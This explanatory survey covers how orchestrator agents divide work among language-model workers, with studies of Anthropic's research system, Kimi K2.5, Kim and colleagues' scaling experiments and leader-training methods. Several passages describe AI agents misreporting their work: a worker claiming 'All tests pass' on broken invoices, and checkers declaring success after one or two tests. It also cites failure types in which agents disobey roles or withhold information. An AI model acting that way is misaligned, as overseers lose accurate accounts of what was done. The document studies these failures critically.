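Here $\pi(\cdot \mid s,z)$ is the probability of each action in state $s$ under skill $z$, $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the average over all skills, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. With two equally likely skills, the extra reward is zero if both give the same action probabilities, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if one always goes left and the other always goes right.

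Ahmad and colleagues trained the agent with 16 simulated partners, each of which kept to one policy for a whole game. They then tested it with partners it had not trained with, and it scored higher than three other methods in all five kitchens. In Cramped Room, for example, it averaged 173 points, compared with 138 for a single-level method and 118 for an earlier hierarchical method.

Ahmad and colleagues also asked people to play with the new agent and with the earlier hierarchical one, and 24 people completed both sessions. Teams with the new agent had higher average scores in every kitchen, such as 118 compared with 80 in Cramped Room. The paper reports improvements of 22% to 47%, but the averages it lists imply 30% to 75%. It doesn't report how much scores varied between people, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

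The single-level method did better than the earlier hierarchical one in four of the five kitchens with simulated partners, and in all five with a model trained to imitate people, so adding a level did not always improve play. The new agent has the extra reward and learns when to end a skill, whereas the earlier one ended skills at random. Either change may have contributed to the new agent's higher scores.

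## How an orchestrator runs language-model workers

Dayan and Hinton's managers choose from a fixed list of commands, and so does the upper level of the kitchen agent. An orchestrator writes its commands in ordinary language, so it can set a subtask that no designer foresaw. But the meaning of these commands isn't fixed in advance, so a worker may interpret "support foreign orders" differently from the orchestrator that wrote it. The orchestrator can detect the difference only from the worker's report, if at all.

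*SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator creates workers while the task is running, lets them work in parallel and combines their results. To create worker $i$, the orchestrator sets

$$h_i = (r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i)$$

Here $r_i$ describes the worker's role, $m_i$ is the model that runs it, $\tau_i$ is the set of tools it may use, and $c_i$ is its local context, which includes the subtask. Any information the worker needs must be in this description or available through its tools.

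### From the request to the plan

The loop begins when the orchestrator reads the request. Suppose the owner of the web shop asks for a shop that accepts orders from abroad. The owner may mean only the European Union without saying so. Unless the orchestrator asks, it has to guess, and the workers will build on the guess.

The orchestrator then plans how to divide the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate memory before it starts any workers. The system cuts off the lead agent's context above 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which could remove an unsaved plan. A saved plan preserves the decisions but may leave out the reasons for them, such as why the orchestrator rejected another way of dividing the work.

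Some ways of dividing work separate information that belongs together. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, advises developers to divide work by the context it requires rather than by type of activity. If one worker writes invoice code and another writes its tests, the second lacks the first's reasons for its choices. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

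The orchestrator also has to choose the number of workers, and models are poor at judging this. Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query. Its engineers then instructed the lead agent to use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research. With each extra worker, more information ends up with a worker other than the one that needs it. Three workers form 3 pairs that may need to know about each other's work, and ten form 45. In a star arrangement, the orchestrator is the only link between them.

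### A vague brief and a good one

The brief is the text that tells a worker what to do. Anthropic found that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. At first, its lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains.

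In the web shop, a vague brief for the third worker might be:

> Make the invoices work for orders from abroad.

The worker finds no rule about currency in the invoice files, so it assumes that prices arrive in euros. It also needs a tax rate and adds one to the price file, which another worker is editing. It then tests the invoices with made-up sample orders priced in euros and reports, "Invoices now support foreign orders. All tests pass." Its own tests do pass, but if the price calculation supplies whole cents, a €45 order will produce an invoice for €4,500.

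A better brief would be:

> Change the invoices so that an order from another EU country shows the buyer's country, the tax rate and the total. The price calculation supplies whole cents. Edit only the invoices folder. Run the invoice tests and the test that places a complete order. Report the files you changed, the result of every test, and anything you assumed about code outside your folder.

This worker might report: "I changed two files. All 14 invoice tests pass. The complete-order test fails because the price calculation supplies no tax rate. I assumed that it will supply one." The second report is more useful, despite the failure, because the orchestrator can now ask the price worker for the missing rate.

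To write the better brief, the orchestrator must first establish that prices are in cents, either by reading the code or by choosing the unit itself. If it gets the unit wrong, so will every worker that follows the brief. Even a good brief leaves out most of the information the orchestrator has. The worker hasn't seen the owner's original request, so it can't notice if the orchestrator misread it. Copying everything into every brief would avoid this, but it would use more tokens and fill each worker's context with material its subtask doesn't need.

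### Running the workers and reading their reports

In Anthropic's research system as of June 2025, the lead agent waited for every worker in a set to finish before continuing. If three workers take 4, 5 and 20 minutes, the lead agent receives the first worker's results 16 minutes after that worker finishes. Meanwhile, it cannot redirect a worker that has misinterpreted its instructions, and the workers cannot coordinate with each other. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) explains that Claude Code can run workers in the background, so the main agent continues its own work while results come in.

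Workers compress what they find before returning it to the orchestrator. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-support agent asks a worker to look up an order whose history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, and the worker returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that this compression is the main benefit of using workers, more important than speed, because every token in the orchestrator's context competes for its attention. Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls the argument exploratory and bases it on one incident.

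A worker must decide what to leave out of its report without knowing what the other workers need. The invoice worker might notice that the checkout page lets buyers leave the country blank. If its brief covers only invoices, it may not mention this, and even if it does, the orchestrator still has to recognise that the checkout worker needs to know. Anthropic calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason, and warns that critical details often disappear after several handoffs.

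A worker can also report its conclusion without the reasoning behind it. In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the accuracy of a leader model that combines the solutions of three other models. The leader was usually most accurate when it saw both the reasoning and the final answers. Reasoning alone mostly worked better than answers alone, although the opposite was true on one of the three test sets. A worker that reports only "all tests pass" therefore leaves out reasoning that a leader could use.

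To lose less information, a worker can save its full result to a file and send the orchestrator a short reference to it. Anthropic recommends this for code, reports and data visualisations. The orchestrator can then open the file to check the worker's summary, but it needs some sign that the summary may be wrong.

### Assigning more work, stopping and combining

After reading the reports, the orchestrator either assigns more work or stops. Anthropic's early agents tended to continue when they already had enough results, or to search endlessly for sources that did not exist. A worker in this kind of system ends when it returns its report, so if the invoices need changing again, a new worker has to reread the files and has no record of what the previous one tried.

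The orchestrator can assign checking to a separate worker. Anthropic reports that this works well in many fields, because a checker can test the result without knowing how the other workers produced it. The main failure is that the checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. Anthropic's remedy is to tell the checker explicitly to run the complete set of tests and to try inputs that should fail. Even after repeated repairs, the work may never pass the check, so Anthropic's sample program stops after three attempts.

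Finally, the orchestrator combines the results. If the workers edited code, it merges their edits, which may conflict. If it is writing an answer, it works mainly from summaries, so it may separate a claim from its evidence or present a worker's guess as fact. The owner of the web shop might read that the shop now accepts foreign orders and never learn that the invoice worker had assumed a tax rate would be supplied.

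### What Anthropic's research system showed

Anthropic's system answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. The lead agent usually starts three to five workers at once, and each can use three or more tools in parallel. A worker searches, judges what it has found, refines its next query and returns a condensed result. The lead agent may then start more workers or change its strategy. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the draft to find a source for each claim. This restores some of the links between claims and sources that were lost when the workers condensed their results.

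In an internal research test at Anthropic, a group with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The group divided the task among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed. Anthropic does not give the two scores behind the 90.2% or say how many tokens each side used.

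In the same article, Anthropic states that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

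These figures don't show how much the leader contributed. Compared with the single agent, the group had a leader, several context windows and probably a much larger token budget, and any of these could have raised its score. Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. But a single agent could also use more tokens by searching for longer, as could several independent agents that each attempt the whole question and then vote on the answer. To isolate the effect of leadership, an experimenter would have to compare the group that has a leader with these alternatives, using the same models and token budget for each.

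The 80% figure is a correlation from a different test, so it doesn't show that giving any agent more tokens would produce the same gain. Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. The board-member example is weak evidence for leadership in particular. Somebody has to divide the list of companies, but the workers hardly need to coordinate after that, because one company's board does not affect another's.

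Anthropic's later advice is more cautious. In January 2026, it said that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. It described teams that had spent months building elaborate systems, then found that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. It recommends several agents when irrelevant material is crowding an agent's context, when parts of a task can run in parallel, or when an agent has too many tools to choose from.

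Anthropic also wrote in January that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computation. The 2025 article had reported that running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90%. That figure compares Anthropic's system with a version that searched sequentially, not with a single agent, so the two statements don't conflict.

### Orchestrators that only direct, and workers that talk

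In Claude Code's usual arrangement, the main agent writes code itself and hands searches and side questions to workers. Some users now have the orchestrator delegate all the work. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes doing this at his one-person company, which makes Mac apps. He used to run several agents at once and copy bug reports between them by hand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's programming app Codex began letting one agent's thread start other threads and send them messages. Groth then gave each project an orchestrator that builds nothing itself. It starts a worker for each outcome, such as a fixed bug, and brings questions and decisions back to him.

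He later added another level, an orchestrator for the whole company that now sends new work to the right project, follows up on anything that has stalled and writes him a daily digest. Written records on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, keep each assignment outside any agent's context. These records matter more as levels are added, because details can be lost at each handoff. If every handoff kept nine tenths of the relevant details, about two thirds would remain after an instruction went down two levels and a report came back up.

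Groth's app Backdrop had 363 commits (saved sets of code changes) from January to early September. In the three weeks beginning 7 September, around when he introduced an orchestrator in Codex, it had 65, 92 and 82. After he moved the arrangement to Claude Opus 5.5, it had 1,516 in one week. Groth credits the new model with the increase because the arrangement had not changed. But he had often worked for a day or more before committing anything, so part of the increase may come from smaller commits, and the counts don't measure whether the app improved.

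When workers can message one another, the invoice worker can ask the price worker which unit to use. This avoids two handoffs, but the orchestrator may not learn what they agreed. Messages can also waste effort. Anthropic's early agents distracted each other with too many updates. Anthropic also warns that agents sharing a store of findings without a coordinator can keep replying to each other's notes, using tokens without getting closer to an answer. Anthropic suggests a time limit, a rule that ends the work when no new findings appear, or an agent that decides when to stop.

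Anthropic also describes teams whose workers keep running from one assignment to the next. A worker that moves one part of a large program to a new framework learns that part's tests and dependencies and retains that knowledge for the next step. Such teams suit work whose parts are largely independent. For most uses, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and short-lived workers, and changing the arrangement only where it causes problems.

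### Training an orchestrator to divide the work

A developer can also train the orchestrator instead of relying on written rules. Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) distinguishes five decisions that training could improve: when to create a worker, which worker to give a task, what to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Lu and colleagues' coordinator, for instance, learned which worker to give a question. None of the works Zhang collected up to May 2026 explicitly trained the decision to stop. Zhang also notes that the public documents on Codex and Claude Code don't reveal whether their developers train the models to coordinate.

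*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI's technical report on its model of that name, describes an orchestrator that learns when to create workers and how to divide a task among them. The workers use fixed earlier versions of the model and do not learn. If they did, it would be hard to know which workers to reward, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each worker did.

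The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the final result. With that term alone, the orchestrator might learn to do everything itself without finding out whether workers would help. The first term therefore rewards it for creating workers. That could teach it to create many workers with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that the workers complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end only the final result counts. Otherwise the orchestrator could keep being rewarded for completed subtasks that don't lead to a correct answer.

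Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which it defines as

$$\sum_t \big(o_t + \max_i w_{t,i}\big)$$

$o_t$ is the number of steps that the orchestrator takes at stage $t$, and $w_{t,i}$ is the number that worker $i$ takes. Among the workers, only the one with the most steps at each stage counts. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three workers take 10, 12 and 30, the stage has 31 critical steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two of 15 steps reduces this to 16, although the orchestrator and workers still take 53 steps in total. The limit therefore encourages the orchestrator to save time but not tokens.

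According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the swarm can have up to 100 workers and make 1,500 tool calls. Zhang cites 300 workers and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6, and notes that both sets of figures come from the company. The table shows the percentage scores that Moonshot reports for K2.5.

| Test | Single agent | Single agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
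| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal swarm test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

*Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm gains 17.8 points over the single agent on BrowseComp. But a single agent that discards its history when its context gets too full gains 14.3 points, which leaves the swarm only 3.5 points ahead. Much of the swarm's advantage on this test may therefore come from keeping contexts short. The gain on WideSearch may have a similar cause. According to the notes to Kimi's announcement, the single agent could not clear its context on that test, and a task counted as failed if the agent ran out of room.

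The swarm was also 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent at reaching a given score on WideSearch, and it saved the most time at the highest scores. This supports the claim that the orchestrator finds parts of a task that can run in parallel. It's less clear how much the training contributed to the final scores. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training, but the published scores compare the trained swarm only with single agents, not with the same workers under an untrained orchestrator.

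### Training a leader to read reports

Estornell and colleagues did include an untrained leader. Three models each attempt the whole question, and the leader reads their solutions and writes its own. The three then see the leader's solution and try again, for five rounds in total. Because the leader does not divide the task, the experiment tests how well it reads and combines reports, not how well it plans or writes briefs.

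The leader was Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and its team consisted of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and another copy of Qwen2.5. Only the leader was trained. After preparatory training on examples of self-correction, it generated several answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for the right format. The method compares each answer's reward with the average for all the leader's answers to that question. If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes answers like the correct one more likely. Estornell and colleagues left out questions that were easy for the team, so the leader trained on those where it had to choose between conflicting solutions or correct them.

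The table gives the percentage of correct answers on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), hard reasoning (BBH) and mathematics (MATH).

| | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 73.4 | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Untrained leader with team | 73.1 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Model trained alone, tested alone | 74.2 | 79.1 | 71.2 |
| Trained leader, tested without its team | 75.7 | 85.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained leader with team | 78.2 | 88.2 | 76.2 |

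Putting an untrained model in charge of three others helped little, and on MMLU it made no clear difference. Training the leader helped much more, but the leader kept much of the gain when it worked without its team. On BBH, the trained leader scored 12.2 points more than the untrained model when both worked alone, and the team added only 2.7. Reading other models' solutions during training had mainly made the leader better at solving the problems itself. On MMLU, the team accounted for about half of the gain.

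The team's variety also mattered on BBH, where the trained leader scored 88.2 with the mixed team but 81.6 with three copies of Qwen2.5. On mathematics, it did about as well with either team.

Estornell and colleagues also addressed the objection that groups do better only because they use more computation. They allowed every method 40 generated answers per question and took a majority vote. Each round uses four answers, three from the team and one from the leader, so a two-round run can be repeated five times, giving five votes. The trained leader still did best on all three tests, with only two rounds. This comparison is fairer than the one behind Anthropic's 90.2%, but it doesn't equalize the number of tokens, because the leader has to read three solutions before writing its own.

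## When central direction helps and when it hurts

Anthropic's internal comparison could not isolate what the leader contributed. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to do so in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025, since revised) by keeping the models, tools and budget the same and changing only how the agents work together. They tested 260 configurations, each combining one of nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one arrangement of agents and one of six benchmarks (public sets of test tasks).

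The study compared a single agent with four kinds of group, each with three workers. Under central direction, an orchestrator divides the task, then checks and combines the results over up to five rounds. In peer debate, the agents exchange arguments for three rounds without a leader. The hybrid also has an orchestrator, but its workers can message each other. Independent agents have no contact, and a program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote, which makes them a weaker baseline than a group that votes.

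The table gives the average share of tasks that each arrangement completed.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Central direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.349 | about 0.55 | 0.631 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web browsing) | 0.318 | about 0.21 | 0.319 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 0.629 | about 0.56 | 0.621 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.506 |
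| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.278 |
| PlanCraft (sequential planning) | 0.568 | 0.170 | 0.282 |

Central direction nearly doubled the score on financial analysis, halved it on planning and made no difference on web browsing. Peer debate did slightly better than central direction on web browsing (0.347) and office tasks (0.664).

Even on financial analysis, most of the gain probably came from having several agents search at once rather than from the leader. Three agents working without contact scored about 20 points higher than one agent, while a group with an orchestrator scored 28 points higher. Peer debate scored 0.609, within about 2 points of central direction.

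The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are much less certain than the others, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, which gives it a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces the error, but the 1.6-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is still too small to count as evidence against central direction.

### Why one task divides and another does not

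In the financial tasks, an orchestrator could have one worker read the news and regulatory announcements, another read a company's filings, and a third assess the effect on its operations. None of them needed the others' results to begin. A single agent did these searches one after another and covered less.

PlanCraft tasks require an agent to make an item in the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrator instead assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two workers were unnecessary because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory.

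Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, calculates the overhead of such a division with invented numbers. Suppose one agent can fix a bug in three steps of 100 tokens each, for a total of 300. If three agents take one step each, they need two handoffs. Each handoff takes 25 tokens for the message, and the recipient uses 20 more to recover context that the message left out. The total rises to 390 tokens, and the agents save no time because each must wait for the previous one to finish.

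Three steps that take 100 time units each would take 300 units one after another. If they can run at the same time, they take 130 units, including 30 for assigning and combining the work, although the token bill still rises.

A single task may contain both kinds of work. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, draw an agent's steps as a graph, linking two steps if one depends on the other. They look for bridges, which are links whose removal would split the graph into separate parts. Suppose the web shop's checkout and invoice work share only the format of a price. That link is a bridge, and an orchestrator can settle the format in its briefs. If the two pieces of work depend on each other at twenty points, removing one link would not separate them, and one agent should probably do both. In their experiments, workers tended to help when the graph had few bridges between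 its parts, and a single agent often did better on tightly linked work. Adding more agents or levels of delegation did not reliably help.

It is harder to tell in advance how well a task will divide. Kim and colleagues score each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1, but central direction had opposite effects on two benchmarks with similar scores, financial analysis (0.407) and planning (0.419). The score also depends partly on how badly groups of agents did on each benchmark, so a developer could not calculate it for a new task without first running groups on that task.

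### What the group spends

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Centrally directed agents took 27.7, or 285% more. Compared with the single agent, independent agents took 58% more turns, peer debate took 263% more and the hybrid took 515% more.

Kim and colleagues state that every arrangement had the same total reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. If so, the centrally directed group had about 170 tokens per turn and the single agent about 670, which would help explain why groups did badly on planning. But other figures in the paper imply that the directed group used about three times as many tokens as the single agent. Their average success rates were almost the same, 0.463 and 0.466, yet the directed group had 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens and the single agent had 67.7. Any such imbalance favoured the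 groups, so it does not weaken the finding that they did worse on planning, but it may account for part of their gain on financial analysis.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a stricter comparison, in which each system had a fixed number of tokens to spend on reasoning. The questions require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. On two sets of questions, with models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families, a single agent matched or beat five kinds of group. One divided the question into subtasks for parallel workers, and others used debate or assigned roles. Groups had an advantage only when something sufficiently impaired the single agent's use of its context. This fits the results for Kimi K2.5, where an agent that cleared its own context performed nearly as well as the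 swarm.

Answering such questions involves no file editing and little tool use, so the result may not carry over to longer work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tests a 2026 model, GPT-5.4, on a harder task, which is to prove mathematically that programs meet their specifications, 423 in all. An orchestrator with workers did about as well as a single agent in shorter runs, up to what the paper calls K = 20. In longer runs, up to K = 50, the single agent solved more on every subset. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the two stayed within a couple of percentage points of each other.

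According to the paper, central direction helps when the first proof strategy is wrong, because the orchestrator can start a new worker with a different one. It can hurt when the strategy is right but needs many small repairs, because each decision by the orchestrator may interrupt the repairs and hand the proof to a worker that lacks the earlier context.

### A threshold near 45%

A leader has less to add when one agent already does well, but its costs remain. Kim and colleagues estimate where the costs overtake the gains by fitting an equation to all 260 configurations. Leaving out smaller terms, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

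$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, the equation predicts that more agents will lower the score.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 were exact, the crossing point could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

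It is also uncertain whether the effect exists beyond these six benchmarks. If all 260 configurations count as independent evidence, the second number has a p-value of 0.004, meaning that a result this strong would rarely occur by chance. But single-agent success depends largely on the benchmark, and there are only six. When the calculation accounts for this, the p-value rises to 0.105. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their best-supported result, but the coefficient that passes this stricter test is a different one. It shows that groups do better on tasks where single agents also do better, but not whether the groups' advantage shrinks.

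Results on individual benchmarks also contradict the rule. A single agent scored 0.344 on Terminal-Bench, below the 45% threshold, yet central direction lowered performance. On office tasks, a single agent scored 0.629, above the threshold, yet peer debate raised the score. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold matched 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, those results are part of the data used to set the threshold, and each comes from only 20 tasks. A developer could reasonably use 45% as a warning to test a single agent first, but not as a strict cutoff.

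The full equation has a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fit. A version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so overhead, message frequency and the other measures of coordination add little predictive power. The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out, although these came from the same benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it.

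Kim and colleagues tested three newer models from 2025, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on web browsing. For each one, the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best. Central direction raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.45 to 0.48, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 0.36 to 0.44 and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 0.34 to 0.48. Each result comes from about 100 tasks, so GPT-5.2's 3-point gain could easily be chance, but Gemini 3.0 Flash's 14-point gain is less likely to be. The older models had shown no average gain on the same benchmark, so the effect of a leader depends on the model as well as the task.

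### Two measures of error

The paper reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for central direction. These factors are not multiples of a single agent's failure rate. A single agent fails 53.4% of the time on average, so even a group that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

Kim and colleagues define two measures. The task-level factor is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

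$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{group}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

The reported failure rate for groups is about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Calculated from the listed average success rates, the ratio is 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centrally directed ones, but it varies widely between tasks. Under central direction, the group fails 0.57 times as often as one agent on financial analysis and 1.66 times as often on planning.

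Kim and colleagues estimate the trace-level factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from the tokens in the agents' records. They intend the factors to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, but it is unclear what the factors count. Independent agents have the highest factor, yet the paper lists no coordination failures for them, since they do not coordinate. They also take only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent. In the fitted equation, the trace-level factor has no significant effect of its own on success. The task-level factor for a similar task is a better guide to whether a leader will reduce failures.

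### A leader that checks the work

A leader can reduce failures by catching workers' mistakes before it combines their results. Banu gives a simple model of this. Suppose $n$ workers each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability $p$ independently of the others, and one remaining error ruins the whole. Without a check, the task succeeds only if every part is right, so it fails with probability

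$$F_{\text{unchecked}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Now suppose the leader catches and repairs a fraction $d$ of the errors. An error then remains in any one part with probability $p(1-d)$, which gives

$$F_{\text{checked}} = 1 - \big(1 - p(1-d)\big)^n$$

With five workers, each with an error rate of 0.05, the task fails with probability $1 - 0.95^5 = 0.226$ if the leader doesn't check their work. If the leader catches three quarters of the errors, the error rate per part drops to 0.0125 and the task fails with probability 0.061.

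The leader may also make mistakes, such as dropping a result when it combines them. If it does so with probability 0.03, the task succeeds with probability $0.97 \times 0.939$, and the failure rate rises from 0.061 to 0.089, still well below 0.226. In this example, the leader would do more harm than good only if its error rate exceeded about 17.6%.

Banu derives limits on amplification from these formulas by dividing the task's failure rate by a single worker's. This ratio is at most $n$ without a check and at most $n(1-d)$ with one, or 5 and 1.25 in the example. But it compares a group that does five parts with an agent that does one. A single agent that did all five parts with the same error rate per part would also fail with probability 0.226. The model therefore supports checking work, whoever does it, but provides no evidence that splitting a task creates errors.

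Banu compares the model with Kim and colleagues' factors of 17.2 and 4.4. The ratio of these factors is 3.9, close to the fourfold reduction in errors that a leader would achieve by catching three quarters of them. The match does not test the model, because Banu's limits concern the probability of failure, whereas Kim and colleagues estimated their factors from token traces. Both factors also exceed 3, the model's maximum for the groups of three workers that Kim and colleagues used. Banu treats the comparison as support only for the order of the two arrangements and concedes that $n$ and $d$ cannot be inferred from the figures. A proper test would insert known errors into workers' results and count how many the leader caught.

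The model assumes that errors are independent, but workers that run on the same language model and read the same brief may all make the same mistake, and a leader that compares their results would find that they agree. The model also leaves out mismatches between parts, such as one file using cents and another using euros. It covers only accidental errors, not workers or leaders that lie.

Kim and colleagues paired strong and weak models from each of three companies on web browsing. With all three companies' models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. These differences are small, but they don't support putting the best model in charge of cheaper workers, which might seem sensible because the leader has to detect everyone else's errors.

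### When a leader repairs a wrong majority

A checking leader can also reject work that was right. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, measured both effects in groups of three agents that answer the same question. The agents first answer separately, and the majority answer is the starting point for every method. A controller then directs further rounds through a short list of actions:

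- *explore* tells an agent to try a different line of reasoning;
- *revise* tells it to change its answer in response to criticism;
- *justify* asks it for evidence;
- *accept* passes its answer on to the final stage;
- *synthesize* combines the accepted answers.

Kwak built three policies from these actions, based on theories of human leadership. The transactional policy accepts answers that meet a standard and sends the rest back. The transformational policy announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different direction to explore. The situational policy chooses actions according to the state of the group, and mainly reopens the discussion when the agents disagree. For comparison, agents also discussed the questions without direction.

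Recovery is the share of wrong first majorities that a method corrects, and breakage is the share of right ones that it spoils. The gain over simply taking the first vote is

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{majority wrong}) \times \text{recovery} - P(\text{majority right}) \times \text{breakage}$$

Across the main experiment, the situational policy corrected 14.0% of wrong first majorities and spoiled 4.1% of correct ones. If the first majority is wrong 10% of the time, the policy corrects 1.4% of all answers and spoils 3.7%. It improves accuracy only if the first majority is wrong more than about 23% of the time. The transactional policy corrected 0.7% of wrong majorities and spoiled 0.2% of correct ones, so it almost always returned the first majority's answer.

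The main experiment tested three policies on three open-weight models and four sets of questions: factual questions, questions about the most likely explanation of an event, judgements of social norms, and a mixture. Only two of the 36 combinations produced a significant gain of at least 5 points over the vote. Both involved Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, on social norms, where the situational policy raised accuracy from 42.7% to 51.3% and the transformational policy raised it to 48.3%.

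The table compares the situational policy with undirected discussion, including two harder sets of questions that Kwak added later.

| Questions and model | First majority wrong | Recovery, undirected | Recovery, situational | Change in accuracy from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms, Llama 4 Scout | 57% | 4% | 28% | +8.0 points |
| Social norms, Gemma 4 | 61% | 2% | 4% | −0.3 |
| Contested moral judgements, Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 2% | 2% | −1.0 |
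| Hard mathematics, Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 41% | 28% | −5.6 |
| Hard mathematics, Gemma 4 | 22% | 76% | 39% | −8.8 |

Direction helped only when the first majority was often wrong, the agents could find a better answer, and ordinary discussion did not lead them to it. The moral judgements did not meet the second condition, because the "correct" answer was whatever most members of an online forum had voted for, and the forum itself was nearly evenly split. Mathematics did not meet the third, because agents often notice a wrong calculation when they examine it. The situational policy tended to end the discussion once two of the three agents agreed, before they had found the mistake.

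Across 24 combinations of model and questions, the difference in recovery between the situational policy and undirected discussion predicted the difference in accuracy well, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Part of this correlation arises because recovery is one of the terms that make up accuracy. Kwak presents the three conditions as a hypothesis because only one combination met all three.

The rule for choosing actions mattered more than having a controller. A controller that picked actions at random corrected fewer than 1% of wrong majorities. Kwak also tried a coordinator that could send the agents any message, which is closer to an ordinary orchestrator. It lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 5.7 to 8.3 points from the first vote on all four question sets. These agents all saw the same question and used no tools, so the experiment tests a leader that manages a discussion, not one that divides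 work.

### How groups fail

Success rates show how often a group fails but not what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by sorting failures into 14 types. Their collection contains 1,642 records of groups at work, from seven software frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The types fall into three categories:

- In system design failures, the instructions or roles are unclear, or an agent disobeys them.
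- In misalignment between agents, an agent might ignore another's input, withhold information or fail to ask about something ambiguous.
- In verification failures, the group stops too early or approves a wrong result.

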